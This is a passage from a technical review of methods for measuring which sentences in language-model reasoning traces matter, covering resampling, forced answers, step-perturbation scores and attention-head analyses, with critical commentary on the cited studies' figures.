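Du's team could compare the same model with and without long reasoning, because its thinking mode can be turned on or off. They called a step's value high if at least 32 of 50 rollouts from that point reached the target answer, enough to be confident that a rollout was more likely than not to reach it. They then sorted responses by how the value changed over the course of the response.

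With thinking off, the value of the correct answer was high from the first step to the last in 24% of responses. Switching thinking on increased that share to 61%. Moving from the smallest model to the largest, with thinking off, increased it from 25% to 39%. Recoveries in the middle of a trace contributed little. Even if every overlong trace that the team dropped had started with a low value, the share with thinking on would still be about 49%, so dropping them doesn't explain the result.

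Du and colleagues take this to mean that the model has effectively solved more of the problems before the response begins. The measurement does not establish that, because a rollout from the start of a trace includes all the reasoning the model then does. A model that needed 300 steps but carried them out correctly every time would have a high value throughout. Bachmann and colleagues give the example of a long multiplication, which a model may do reliably but still has to work through. The result does show that when thinking is on, success seldom depends on a single lucky sentence.

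With thinking on, the value of the eventual wrong answer climbed gradually in 59% of incorrect responses and suddenly, with a single step accounting for at least half of the climb, in 24%. With thinking off, it climbed gradually in 39% to 46% and suddenly in 48% to 56%. Thought anchors, meaning sentences with outsized influence, therefore better describe how the shorter solutions produced with thinking off go wrong. Part of the difference again comes from length, because each step accounts for less of the climb when there are more steps.

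Bachmann and colleagues also compare reasoning models with others, using correct responses to AIME 2024 problems that each model could not always solve:

| Model | Reasoning model? | Traces with a sharp rise | Traces with a sharp drop | Traces with a steady rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | No | 40% | 5% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | 62% | 9.5% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | No | 46% | 33% | 15% |
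| Llama 3.1-70B | No | 37% | 40% | 17% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Yes | 55% | 41% | 15% |
| Qwen3-32B | Yes | 36% | 18% | 36% |

They conclude that reasoning models go off on more tangents and progress less steadily. The figures support this only weakly, because the two Llama models, which are not reasoning models, drop about as often as the small Qwen3 model and more often than the large one. The differences between model families are as big as any difference that reasoning could explain, so the comparison within one network is much better evidence.

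### KL divergence or advantage

Movement among irrelevant answers, the basis of the objection that Du and colleagues raise to KL divergence, can produce a very large figure. Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 19, and a step has this effect:

| Answer | Rollouts without the step | Rollouts with the step |
|---|---|---|
| 19 (correct) | 10% | 10% |
| 20 | 80% | 10% |
| 18 | 10% | 80% |

The divergence is 0.8 × ln 8 − 0.1 × ln 8, or about 1.46 nats. That is 2.5 times the divergence for a step that raises accuracy from 30% to 80% (0.58 nats). Yet the step leaves the model's chance of being right unchanged, so its advantage for the correct answer is zero.

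The objection matters more for some purposes than for others. If the trace went on to answer 18, the step's self-advantage is +0.7, and it scores highly on both measures. The

measures differ only if the trace ended in 19. Even then, someone looking for sentences that redirect the reasoning might prefer KL divergence, since a step that moves the model from one wrong method to another has redirected it.

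The difference in measures could explain some of the disagreement about plans. A change of method may often replace one wrong answer with another, which would give plans a high KL divergence but a low advantage in traces that ended correctly. Du's team has released its rollouts, so other researchers could test this by calculating KL divergence on the same traces, which would separate the effect of the measure from the effects of different models and problems.

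Advantage can be zero even for a step the solution depends on, if the model reliably writes that step. Say a solution requires 48 × 37, and the model always works out 1,776 correctly. If 90% of rollouts started just before that line succeed, so do 90% of those started just after it, and the line's advantage is zero. That value is reasonable for predicting the outcome, but it would mislead anyone trying to shorten the trace, because the model might fail if it were prevented from multiplying.

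Counterfactual importance is meant to show what happens without a step, but it can't do so for reliable steps either, because almost no replacements survive the filter. Du and colleagues did not measure the advantage over all other steps, because it is hard to decide whether two steps really differ. Resampling by either method therefore does not establish whether the model needs its reliable steps.

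A flat value can show that the prompt has largely settled the answer before the reasoning begins. In a separate experiment, Du's team gave the 1.7-billion-parameter model, with thinking on, 100 forum posts in which people asked whether they had behaved badly and readers had overwhelmingly judged that they had. The team then added one sentence to the prompt stating that an expert thought the poster was not in the wrong. The model agreed with the expert in 95% of cases, and the share of responses with any consequential step fell from 58% to 15%. In one example, the trace weighs arguments on both sides, but nearly every rollout from every point in it ends in the expert's answer, so the deliberation made no measurable difference to the verdict.

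### Whether the wording gives a step away

In a trace for a geometry problem, the model with thinking on twice suspects that it has made an error. At step 220, it writes "maybe I made an error in the problem setup" and decides to check again. This suspicion does not change the probability of the eventual answer, which is correct. At step 305, it writes "maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A". This raises the probability from about 52% to about 94%, because it leads the model to find a wrong sign in the position of that point.

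The remark about point A names a specific place to look, which might make it stand out in hindsight, but a long trace can contain many specific suspicions that come to nothing. Du and colleagues tested whether other language models could tell such suspicions from useful ones. The judges were four Qwen models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. Each was given the question, the correct answer, the whole response and one step, and was asked to rate the step's advantage from −1 to 1. The team also trained critics from the same four models on the measured values, so that the critics could learn whatever clues the text contains.

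The team scored them by ranking all steps by predicted importance and calculating the area under the precision-recall curve. This area combines the share of flagged steps that are consequential with the share of consequential steps that are flagged. A perfect ranking scores 1, while a random one scores about as much as the share of all steps that are consequential, here roughly 0.02.

A score of 1 is impossible in practice because the labels come from a limited number of rollouts. Du and colleagues estimated a realistic maximum, or noise ceiling, of about 0.6 by using half of the rollouts to predict labels based on the other half. The best judge scored 0.065 on the main benchmarks and 0.080 on AMC 23, which the team had kept out of the critics' training.

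Training helped a great deal with incorrect responses, where critics scored 0.28 to 0.30 on the main benchmarks. On correct responses, they reached only 0.065 to 0.10. The gap is clearest among the 0.5% of steps that the critics rated most important:

| Benchmarks | Truly consequential, correct responses | Noise ceiling | Truly consequential, incorrect responses | Noise ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
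| Used in training | 8–16% | 72% | 55–60% | 61–62% |
| AMC 23 | 18–29% | 56% | 55–72% | 61–62% |

Critics may succeed on incorrect responses partly by flagging the statement of the final answer, which is often consequential in those responses and easy to recognise. Du and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that an obvious mistake may be easier to spot than the insight that leads to a solution. Larger critics did little better than small ones at finding consequential steps. With thinking turned on, the critics fell even further short of their ceiling.

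These failures limit how much we can learn about a particular trace from its step categories. GPT-5.4-mini assigned the categories by reading the text, and the critics had the same text. If plans or expressions of doubt reliably marked the turning points of correct solutions, the trained critics should have been able to use them. Uncertainty management can still be the category with the highest share of consequential steps, but that share is still low because consequential steps are rare. Even if expressions of doubt were consequential five times as often as the average step with thinking on, 97.5% of them would not be consequential.

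The model's internal state may hold more information than its words do. *Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?* describes probes, small classifiers that reliably identify important sentences from a model's internal activations, without the hundreds of rollouts that resampling requires. The probes predict a resampling score for sentences, whereas Du's critics had to find rare jumps in value, so their success rates are not directly comparable. A fair comparison would train a probe and a text-only critic on the same steps and measure both against the same noise ceiling.

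## Forcing early answers and altering steps

Resampling and advantage both let a model finish its reasoning, so the measured effect of a sentence includes its influence on later steps. Other experiments exclude that influence. Researchers stop the model partway and make it answer at once, or they change a step and check whether the immediate answer changes. Several teams using these methods have found that much of a trace, including many expressions of doubt, has almost no effect on the immediate answer.

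### Stopping the model after each sentence

Bogdan and colleagues measured forced-answer importance on the same traces they had resampled. After each sentence, they added "Therefore, the final answer is" and had the model complete the answer 100 times. A sentence's score is the KL divergence between the distributions of answers forced just before and just after it. This method takes much less compute than resampling because an immediate answer is only a few tokens long.

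Active computation sentences had the highest average importance in the forced-answer test, whereas planning and uncertainty-management sentences ranked highest under resampling. Both tests used the same model, problems and sentence labels, so the difference must come from how importance was measured.

A short invented trace, with invented percentages, shows how both rankings can be right. A model has to count the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 2 or 3. The correct answer is 67, and the model always answers either 67 or 83.

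| Sentence | Immediate answers of 67 just after it | Rollouts from there that end in 67 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. "There are 50 multiples of 2 and 33 multiples of 3, so 83 in total." | 5% | 40% |
| 2. "Wait, did I count some numbers twice?" | 10% | 95% |
| 3. "The multiples of 6 are in both groups, and there are 16 of them." | 40% | 97% |
| 4. "83 − 16 = 67." | 99% | 99% |

Sentence 2 barely changes the immediate answer, because 83 is still the only total in the text, so its forced-answer importance is about 0.02 nats. But it makes the model look for the overlap, and its importance is 1.14 nats when the same formula is applied to the rollouts. Sentence 4's importance is 2.09 nats for immediate answers and 0.01 nats for rollouts, because by then the model would almost always have done the subtraction without it.

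Bogdan and colleagues point out that if a solution depends on a calculation the model reliably makes late in the trace, any answer forced before then will be wrong, so the test cannot show which of the earlier sentences helped.

The prompt that forces an answer can also distort the result, because the model did not write it. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared forced answers with probes that predict a model's final answer from its internal activations. In the distilled versions of R1, the probes became more accurate as the trace went on, but forced answers lagged behind. Bogdan's team used one of these models, the 14-billion-parameter version. If its forced answers lag behind its internal state, the test may give too much credit to late sentences that state a result explicitly.

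Formatting can also affect forced answers. In *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) cut traces at every tenth of their length and forced an answer to a multiple-choice question. Qwen3-8B used the notation for a boxed answer in 27% of its traces, which pushed its forced answers towards option A and made its measured accuracy fall over the last tenth of the trace.

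Forced answers do respond to the content of the reasoning, though. Ballon and colleagues tested five Qwen3 and gpt-oss models on two sets of questions, and accuracy generally rose along the trace, most steeply after the 60% mark. They then replaced the reasoning with other text of the same length:

| Text before the forced answer | Change in accuracy compared with no reasoning (percentage points) |
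|---|---|
| The model's full trace | +18.1 to +33.1 |
| Random tokens | −3.9 to +4.2 |
| Reasoning about a different question | −18.4 to +3.0 |
| The model's own tokens in random order | +0.3 to +10.8 |

Length and a reasoning-like style therefore explain little of the gain. To answer well, the model needs the actual argument, with its steps in order. But the study divides traces by length, not function, so it doesn't show which kinds of sentence the argument depends on.

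### The True-Thinking Score

A researcher can also alter a step instead of comparing the answer before and after it. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) based their True-Thinking Score on this idea in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*. They treat each sentence as a step and add random amounts between −3 and +3 to the numbers in it, so "83 − 16 = 67" might become "85 − 15 = 69". They then stop the model right after the step and record the probability it assigns to y*, its answer after the complete, unaltered trace.

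The score combines two comparisons. Let s be the original step and s′ the altered one:

necessity = P(y* | original earlier steps, s) − P(y* | original earlier steps, s′)

sufficiency = P(y* | altered earlier steps, s) − P(y* | altered earlier steps, s′)

True-Thinking Score = ½ ( |necessity| + |sufficiency| )

Necessity is low if the model can get the answer from the earlier steps despite the error. The sufficiency term covers steps that repeat information the model already has. Sufficiency is high if a correct step can lead the model to the answer even though the numbers before it are wrong. The absolute values mean a step counts equally whether it pushes the model towards y* or away from it.

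Suppose altering sentence 4 in the invented trace lowers the probability of 67 from 99% to 60% when the earlier sentences are intact, and from 80% to 5% when their numbers are wrong. Necessity is then 0.39, sufficiency is 0.75, and the score is 0.57.

Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or less, meaning that it has minimal effect on the answer. A May 2026 revision of their paper covers eleven models with 1.5 billion to about a trillion parameters. Most steps score low and a few score very high. In the 7-billion-parameter distilled version of R1, the mean score on AIME problems is around 0.03, and only 6.4% of steps score above 0.3 and 2.3% above 0.7.

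Larger models tend to have fewer decorative steps, but not consistently. On MATH problems, nearly 60% of steps are decorative in Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% in the trillion-parameter Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% in the much smaller Nemotron3-Super-120B. High-scoring and low-scoring steps alternate within a trace, although later steps score higher on average.

A score near zero is ambiguous. Once the model has the answer, altering a step may leave the answer's probability close to 1, so the step scores near zero because it is redundant. Early in a trace, the probability may be close to 0 with either version of the step because the model can't give the answer yet. The step then also scores near zero, even though it may be essential to later steps.

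Zhao and colleagues tested whether low-scoring steps are dispensable by deleting steps from finished traces and having Nemotron3-Super-120B answer from what was left. Deleting the lowest-scoring half preserved most of its accuracy, while deleting high-scoring steps quickly reduced it. The text left after deleting low-scoring steps is therefore enough to answer from, but the model that wrote it might not have been able to do so without those steps, because deleting a plan from a finished trace leaves in place the calculations the plan led to.

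A second experiment comes closer to testing that. The team fine-tuned Nemotron3-Nano-30B on 300 traces from which it had removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps. The model then wrote its own, shorter traces for new problems. On MATH, its accuracy stayed at 88% while the average length fell from 732 tokens to 488. (The paper calls this a 66% reduction, but it is one third.) On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 76% to 87% and length fell from 349 tokens to 279. So the model could do without much of what it used to write, although we can't tell from these figures whether it now planned less, doubted less or simply repeated fewer calculations.

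### Altered calculations and deleted plans

Zhao and colleagues report that most low-scoring steps are intermediate calculations and that some are self-verification steps. This does not necessarily contradict the forced-answer result, in which calculations mattered most. Calculations are the most common kind of sentence, at least in the traces that Bogdan's team labelled, so they could make up most of both the low-scoring and high-scoring groups. A comparison would need the share of each type that scores low.

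The categories also differ from the eight that Bogdan's team used. Zhao and colleagues sorted low-scoring steps by simple rules about wording. They classed a step as a verification if it contained "check" or "verify", a restatement if it contained "therefore", and a calculation if it contained equations or digits. They also had categories for setting up notation and for proposing an alternative route, but none for plans in general or for doubt.

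A more basic problem is that many plans and expressions of doubt contain no numbers to change, so Zhao and colleagues delete these steps instead. The score therefore measures the effect of making a calculation wrong but the effect of removing a plan. A wrong calculation gives the model false information that it may copy into its answer, while deleting a plan adds nothing false. This can make a calculation look more influential than a plan even if the model relies on both equally. For the sufficiency term, the team changes only the numbers in the earlier steps, so plans and doubts in that context stay the same.

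Forcing an answer immediately after the step adds to the disadvantage. Suppose that deleting "Wait, did I count some numbers twice?" lowers the probability that the model immediately answers 67 from 10% to 5%, and has no effect when the earlier numbers are wrong. The sentence scores 0.025, although it raised the share of correct rollouts from 40% to 95%. Ranking plans, doubts and calculations by True-Thinking Score would therefore be little help in identifying which of them direct the reasoning.

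Zhao and colleagues used a more even-handed method on everyday-knowledge questions, where most reasoning contains no numbers. They had GPT-5 rewrite each step with a subtle distortion, for example replacing "bookstores" with "train stations" in a sentence about where magazines are sold. The scores again had a long tail. In mathematics, the same method could replace one plan with another, which would make the comparison between types of step much fairer.

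*Decorative Chain-of-Thought* (Saffarini) also tests errors that do not involve numbers. The experiment gave eleven Claude and GPT models 30 problems and altered the reasoning for each problem in four ways: an arithmetic error, a reversed piece of logic, a swapped fact or a deleted step. In roughly a fifth of the 1,320 trials, the answer did not depend on the written reasoning, even though the model could repeat the corrupted reasoning when asked. The newest models' answers depended on the reasoning more often than those of older and smaller models. The result extends the finding about unused steps to commercial models and other kinds of error, but the main reported rates combine all four changes.

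Some of the low-scoring examples that Zhao and colleagues give are expressions of doubt:

- In a problem about an octagon, the model has found a side of 4.14 inches. It writes "Wait", recalculates the figure to more decimal places and gets 4.14 again.
- In a percentage problem, it has worked out that 20% of 50% of 80 is 8, then tries multiplying the percentages first.
- In a geometry problem, it goes back and forth about how to split a quadrilateral into triangles. When it finally adds up the areas, it remarks that the total is the same as before.

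In all three, the model already had the answer, so the immediate answer was unlikely to change. The checks could still have mattered if they had revealed an error.

Sometimes a model makes little use of the information in a correct check, even when it needs it. Zhao and colleagues studied cases where the model gave a wrong answer despite a correct self-verification, after they had put errors into the earlier steps. They computed the average difference in internal activations between high-scoring and low-scoring steps, and added it to the activations at the verification. At best, this corrected the answer in about 51% of these cases.

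### The point where the answer settles

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, used forced answers to find out when a model reaches its final answer. They tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and a Gemma 4 model on mathematics, logic puzzles and graduate-level science questions. After each sentence, they forced an answer and recorded the model's confidence, based on the probability of the answer's first token. If pᵢ is the confidence after sentence i, the commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest increase:

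i* = the i that maximises pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁

The team excluded traces in which the model could answer correctly without reasoning or in which reasoning raised its confidence by less than 0.5. In the remaining traces, confidence usually rose in one jump. For gpt-oss-20b on MATH problems, the largest increase was typically 4.6 times the second largest.

The boundary's position depended mainly on the model. The Gemma model typically reached it after 13% to 23% of the trace, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. From then on, confidence stayed above the halfway point between its level without reasoning and its level after the full trace. Scalena and colleagues call the later steps epiphenomenal, meaning they accompany the answer without affecting it.

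They tested this on gpt-oss-20b by altering numbers in AIME traces and checking whether the final answer stayed the same:

| Share of numbers altered | Same answer, numbers altered up to the boundary | Same answer, numbers altered after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The comparison is somewhat biased towards their conclusion. When they altered numbers up to the boundary, they also removed the rest of the trace, so no correct later step could make up for the damage. When they altered later numbers, all the correct earlier reasoning remained. Even so, changing half of the later numbers changed 28% of the answers. The later steps evidently have little effect as originally written but can still change the answer if they contain errors.

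The study looked for words such as "wait", "but", "check" and "let's" among the first three words of each sentence, but did not sort sentences into plans, doubts and calculations. These openings were about equally common before and after the boundary, though "let's" was slightly more common before it in two of the three models. A sentence that starts with "Wait" therefore does not indicate that the immediate answer is still open.

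In many traces, Scalena and colleagues found that the model made and then abandoned one or more confident guesses before the boundary. For gpt-oss-20b on MATH, traces with such a guess averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for traces that went directly to the final answer. Different traces for the same problem often contained the same wrong guesses. Something in the earlier text must lead the model to abandon them. Expressions of doubt are an obvious candidate, but comparing opening words cannot establish that.

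### Doubt when the model already has an answer

Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when a model has already reached its answer but keeps writing as though it were still working it out. Their main experiments used gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek's full 671-billion-parameter R1. They used probes, forced answers, and another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the partial trace and reported whether the trace had reached an answer.

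The amount of performative reasoning depended on the type of question. On MMLU-Redux, a broad test made up largely of recall questions, the probes and forced answers could identify R1's final answer near the start of a trace, long before the reader could. On the harder science questions of GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started with low accuracy and improved together. In one MMLU example, R1 writes that it needs to recall what "New World Order" means and goes through the four options three times, while the probe's confidence in the eventual answer stays above 90%.

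Boppana and colleagues then tested whether expressions of reconsideration are performative as well. They picked out the R1 traces on MMLU in which the probe was at least 90% confident from beginning to end, 215 of 522, and compared them with the rest. Gemini labelled the steps:

| Kind of step | Share of steps in high-confidence traces | Share of steps in other traces |
|---|---|---|
| Reconsideration | 1.5% | 3.3% |
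| Sudden realisation | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| Backtracking | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Total | 2.0% | 4.5% |

In the table, steps expressing doubt are 44% as common in confident traces as in other traces, so doubt does tend to accompany real uncertainty. But that rate is too high to support the abstract's claim that these steps occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief. The table also compares whole responses, and difficult questions may produce both low confidence and frequent doubt without any particular doubt changing the answer.

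Boppana and colleagues ran a stricter test of whether doubt and changes in the internal answer occur close together. They counted a change of at least 20 percentage points in the probe's leading answer as a shift and looked at windows of ten steps. For R1 on MMLU, reconsiderations were about twice as common after a shift as at other times, which suggests that the model's internal answer changed first and the text followed. This relationship disappeared on GPQA-Diamond. For gpt-oss-120b, doubt tended to come before the shift. The results also changed substantially with window length and shift size, and the team concludes that there is no reliable pattern.

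In one question about Python 3, R1 becomes about 90% confident in an answer that would be right for Python 2. At step 38, the text addresses the difference between the two versions, and both the text and the probe switch to a new answer. This looks like a real change in the answer R1 favors, but the timing data do not show how typical such changes are.

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for the same mismatch in nine models on seven benchmarks. At each step, they used the model's internal layers to estimate the probability it gave to the correct answer, and counted the model as committed if this exceeded 0.3. They compared this with whether the answer had appeared in the text. The two agreed on 61.9% of steps on average.

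Li and colleagues sorted the mismatches by pattern, not by sentence function, so the study does not compare plans, doubts and calculations. The largest group, 58.0% of mismatches, is what they call confabulated steps, during which the internal probability hardly changes. They interpret these as text written after the model has committed to an answer. But their definition also includes steps where the text already contains the answer and the internal probability stays low. About 85% of confabulated steps came from responses in which the model did not commit to an answer at least two steps before writing it, so many of these steps probably do not fit the interpretation.

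Their experiments give more direct evidence that some of this text is dispensable. Replacing the text of steps that met only the "confabulated" criterion changed accuracy by just 0.2 percentage points, while replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered it more. Cutting a trace at such a step also gave accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting it at a random step, though part of that difference could arise if these steps tend to come later and leave more reasoning in place. The responses were typically only two to eight steps long, so a plan had few later steps to influence.

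### Answering now or carrying on

Ballon and colleagues compared immediate answers with continued reasoning from the same text. They took partial traces from which one model gave a wrong immediate answer and passed them to another, usually stronger, model. The second model either had to answer at once or could continue reasoning first. Immediate answers often repeated the first model's mistake, but when the stronger models could continue, they often backtracked and reached the correct answer.

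Forcing a model to answer partway through its reasoning shows which answer is available from the text so far. This can show when a result becomes available, including whether the model had it long before writing it down, but it cannot identify the sentence that led the model toward that result. The high scores of calculation sentences are therefore evidence about when answers become available, and they do not contradict the claim that sentences expressing plans and doubts determine the direction of the reasoning.

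The same limit applies to doubt that comes after an answer is available. In the hexadecimal trace, forcing an answer just after sentence 41 would probably have produced 19, but rollouts could still end in 20 until sentence 73. A study based only on forced answers might conclude that the doubts and checks in between had no effect on the answer. To test this, a researcher would have to resample from just after the commitment boundary, both with the doubt in place and with it replaced by a different sentence.

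## Which sentences later text attends to

The experiments so far estimate a sentence's influence from the text or answers a model produces. Bogdan and colleagues also looked for that influence in the model's attention heads. When the model processes a token, each attention head assigns a weight to every token up to that point, and the weights sum to 1. The head then passes on information from those tokens in proportion to their weights. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the study's main model, has 1,920 heads, 40 in each of its 48 layers.

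Some of these heads attend mainly to a few earlier sentences. They attend most to plans, expressions of doubt and self-checks, and very little to calculations. This partly matches the ranking from resampling, although self-checks scored low there.

### Receiver heads

For each attention head, the team averaged the attention weights between tokens to get one weight for every pair of sentences. They then scored each sentence by the average attention it received from later sentences, leaving out the nearest ones to focus on long-range attention.

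Kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few values lie far from the rest, measures how unevenly a head spreads its attention. It would be about 18 if 5 of 100 sentences shared all the attention equally, and 1 if 50 did. Bogdan and colleagues call the heads with high kurtosis "receiver heads" and used the top 16 for their main comparison of sentence types.

Heads with high kurtosis on one half of the problems tended to have it on the other half (a correlation of 0.67). The top 16 heads tended to focus on the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60 between pairs. But randomly chosen heads had a correlation of 0.45, so much of this agreement is not specific to receiver heads.

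### Attention to plans, doubts and checks

| Type of sentence | Attention from receiver heads | Counterfactual importance |
|---|---|---|
| Plan generation | Among the highest | High |
| Uncertainty management | Among the highest | High |
| Self checking | Among the highest | Low |
| Fact retrieval | Lower | Lower |
| Active computation | Very low | Lower |

In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, plans, doubts and self-checks also received the most attention, but the differences looked smaller, so the team compared the sentence types within each trace using paired t-tests. Each of the three received significantly more attention than both recalled facts and calculations (p ≤ 0.01 in all six comparisons).

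Those p-values are probably somewhat too low. The team used the top 64 heads for this model because the differences were larger than with fewer heads, and two traces came from each of the ten problems. But the order of the sentence types did not depend on the number of heads.

The hexadecimal trace helps explain the different results for self checking. Attention there peaks at sentences that start a calculation or state a key conclusion, which divides the trace into passages. Sentence 46, "Wait, let me check my calculations again", opens one of these passages, and the model then repeats the whole conversion to decimal and gets 419,430 again. Later text may attend to a check like this because it can organise the next dozen sentences, even if replacing it would hardly affect the answer.

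The low score for calculations is more surprising, because later lines have to use their results. This may be partly because the score averages over tokens. If later text attends only to the "419,430" in a long line of arithmetic, the rest of the line pulls the average down. A short sentence such as "Let me check that" has fewer tokens to dilute its score.

Li, Dong and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning* by scoring individual tokens. They used Qwen3-4B-Base, a model without reasoning training, and selected the attention heads that on average attended furthest back. The tokens that received the most attention from these heads tended to be important definitions, intermediate results or decision points. Intermediate results therefore do attract attention at the token level, although the team did not compare sentence types.

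The choice of heads made little difference to which tokens stood out. Li and colleagues also identified receiver heads in this model, and the attention peaks from the two groups of heads coincided 60.84% of the time, compared with 22.41% expected by chance.

They then tested whether the tokens that received the most attention affected the text that followed. In 70 mathematics problems, they replaced a token with one of the model's other likely choices and let the model continue, always taking the most probable next token. They measured the overlap in content words between the new continuation and the original, where 1 means identical sets of words. The overlap averaged 0.534 after changes to high-attention tokens and 0.631 after changes to low-attention ones. In 87% of trials, changing the high-attention tokens altered the text more than changing the low-attention ones.

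The experiment shows that attention is some evidence of a token's influence on later wording. Attention is weaker evidence of influence on the answer. Replacing a number or key term will change many later words because the model repeats it, even if the method and answer stay the same.

### Position in the trace

Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that a sentence's position affects its receiver-head score in two opposing ways. A head's weights always add up to 1, so sentences late in a trace have to share attention with more sentences, which lowers their scores. By sentence 20, two sentences might each receive half the attention, whereas by sentence 100, ten might each receive a tenth. But sentences also receive more attention from text close to them, and late sentences have only nearby text after them, which raises their scores.

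The team's only correction was to leave out the nearest four sentences. In exploratory analyses, they found no sign that position invalidated the results, but they saw no reason to expect the two effects to cancel out.

Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found a similar problem with AttriCoT, a method for estimating how much each step in a trace affects later ones. In many of their comparisons, the average effect rose steeply towards the end of the trace. They attribute this to averaging over all later steps when a step mostly affects the next few. If a step's effects add up to 1, they average 0.01 over 100 later steps and 0.1 over 10. The steep rise disappeared when they gave nearby steps more weight.

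Receiver-head scores are also plain averages over later sentences, so they may show some of the same rise, although leaving out the nearest sentences should reduce it. The rise would increase the scores of self checks most, because they tend to come in the second half of a trace, so their high score is less reliable than the scores for plans and doubts.

### Agreement with resampling

High attention to a sentence does not prove that the sentence affects later text, because the rest of the network may not use the information that an attention head passes on. Bogdan and colleagues therefore compared attention with two measures of a sentence's effect.

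One was the effect of a sentence on later sentences under resampling. The other came from attention suppression. The team blocked all attention to a sentence, in every head and layer, without changing the written trace, and used KL divergence to measure how much the model's predictions for the tokens in each later sentence shifted.

The comparisons use Spearman's correlation, which measures how similarly two methods rank the same items. It is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for unrelated ones.

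| Comparison | Average correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver-head attention and resampling | 0.22 | 0.17 to 0.30 |
| Receiver-head attention and attention suppression | 0.19 | 0.10 to 0.28 |
| Attention suppression and resampling, all pairs of sentences | 0.20 | 0.12 to 0.27 |
| Attention suppression and resampling, pairs fewer than five sentences apart | 0.34 | 0.27 to 0.40 |

The correlation between attention and resampling was positive in 18 of the 20 traces, and the correlation between suppression and resampling was positive in 19. Agreement this consistent would rarely occur by chance.

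The correlation of 0.22 is also weak. If we pick two sentences from a trace at random, the one that receives more attention will have the larger effect about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. About 18% of the sentences in the top tenth for attention would also be in the top tenth for effect. Both figures assume that the two measures follow a joint normal distribution. Measuring attention takes much less compute than resampling, so it could help researchers decide which sentences to resample first, but it cannot replace resampling for judging a particular sentence.

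The true relationship may be stronger, because random error in the resampling estimates lowers the measured correlation. If half of the variation in those estimates were error, a measured correlation of 0.22 would be about 0.31 without it.

However, position could produce some of the agreement. If early sentences both receive more attention and affect more of the later text, the two measures will correlate even if attention has nothing to do with the effect. Distance could also produce some of the agreement between suppression and resampling. Wei and colleagues found that the effect of one step on another falls quickly over the first few steps and then levels off. If both measures decline this way, that might explain why their correlation is highest for nearby sentences. Bogdan and colleagues instead suggest that nearby pairs better reflect direct effects, which suppression is meant to measure.

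The correlations also don't confirm the ranking of sentence types, because they compare individual sentences and because the resampling measure used here is a sentence's effect on later sentences, not on the final answer. The two methods agree weakly across all sentences but disagree about self-checking sentences as a category.

The hexadecimal trace shows why suppression and resampling might differ. Suppression picked out five strong links:

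- from the doubt about 20 bits in sentence 12 to the figure of 19 bits in sentence 43, and to the explanation about leading zeros in sentence 66
- from sentence 43 to the question in sentence 65 about why the two figures differ
- from the decimal value in sentence 32 to the decision to check it in sentence 46, and to the confirmation in sentence 59

None of these links starts at sentence 13, the plan to convert to decimal, although it had the highest counterfactual importance in the trace. Suppressing that sentence leaves the conversion itself in the text, so the model can still predict what comes later, whereas resampling it can remove the conversion along with the plan.

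Unlike resampling, suppression makes the model process a text with an unreadable gap. The model would not normally encounter such a gap, and its predictions may shift for that reason alone.

### Removing receiver heads

If receiver heads are important for reasoning, disabling them should harm accuracy more than disabling other heads. Bogdan and colleagues tested this with the 14-billion-parameter model on 32 MATH problems, with 16 attempts at each. For comparison, they disabled the same number of heads in each layer, choosing non-receiver heads where possible.

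| Heads disabled | Accuracy without receiver heads | Accuracy without other heads |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| 256 | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| 512 | 27.7% | 37.3% |

Disabling 128 heads of either kind did not significantly change accuracy, and disabling 256 showed no clear difference between the two kinds. With 512 disabled, accuracy differed significantly between the two kinds, by nearly 10 percentage points (p = 0.02). This difference stayed about the same when the team excluded attempts that reached the length limit without an answer.

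The 512 disabled heads make up more than a quarter of the network's heads. Accuracy fell by 36 points when the team disabled receiver heads and by 27 points when they disabled other heads, so disabling other heads did about three quarters as much damage. Many of the 512 also have much lower kurtosis than the 16 used to rank the sentence types. The experiment therefore gives some evidence that heads with concentrated attention matter more than others. It doesn't show that they matter because they attend to planning and uncertainty-management sentences, since heads have many functions and disabling one removes all of them.

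A more direct test would disable the heads, resample, and check whether plans lose their influence. In an informal follow-up on one of the ten problems, plans became more important and calculations less important after 20 receiver heads were removed. One would expect the opposite if plans exerted their influence through these heads. But the follow-up used only 12 rollouts. With 12 on each side of the comparison, the probability of an answer would have to change by about 57 percentage points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it, so the result may well be noise.

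### Does reasoning training create receiver heads?

Bogdan and colleagues also gave the reasoning traces to the base version of Qwen-14B, which had not been trained on R1's output. The most-attended sentences received up to 1.8 times as much attention from the top 16 heads in the reasoning model as in the base model. This would fit the idea that models learn to concentrate on important sentences when they learn to reason.

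But the difference did not appear when the team repeated the test with R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and they call the conclusion "somewhat tenuous". The comparison also favors the reasoning model, because it wrote the traces that both models process. Li and colleagues found tokens that attract sustained attention in a base model's own responses, so the general pattern does not require reasoning training, though such training may strengthen it in some models.

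### Labels for high-attention sentences in other traces

*Protecting the Trace* (Hartman, Jayaraman and colleagues, 2026) used thought anchors to delete important sentences from a model's published traces, so that competitors could not easily train a copy on them. The April 2026 version selected sentences by openings such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which takes less computation than finding receiver heads.

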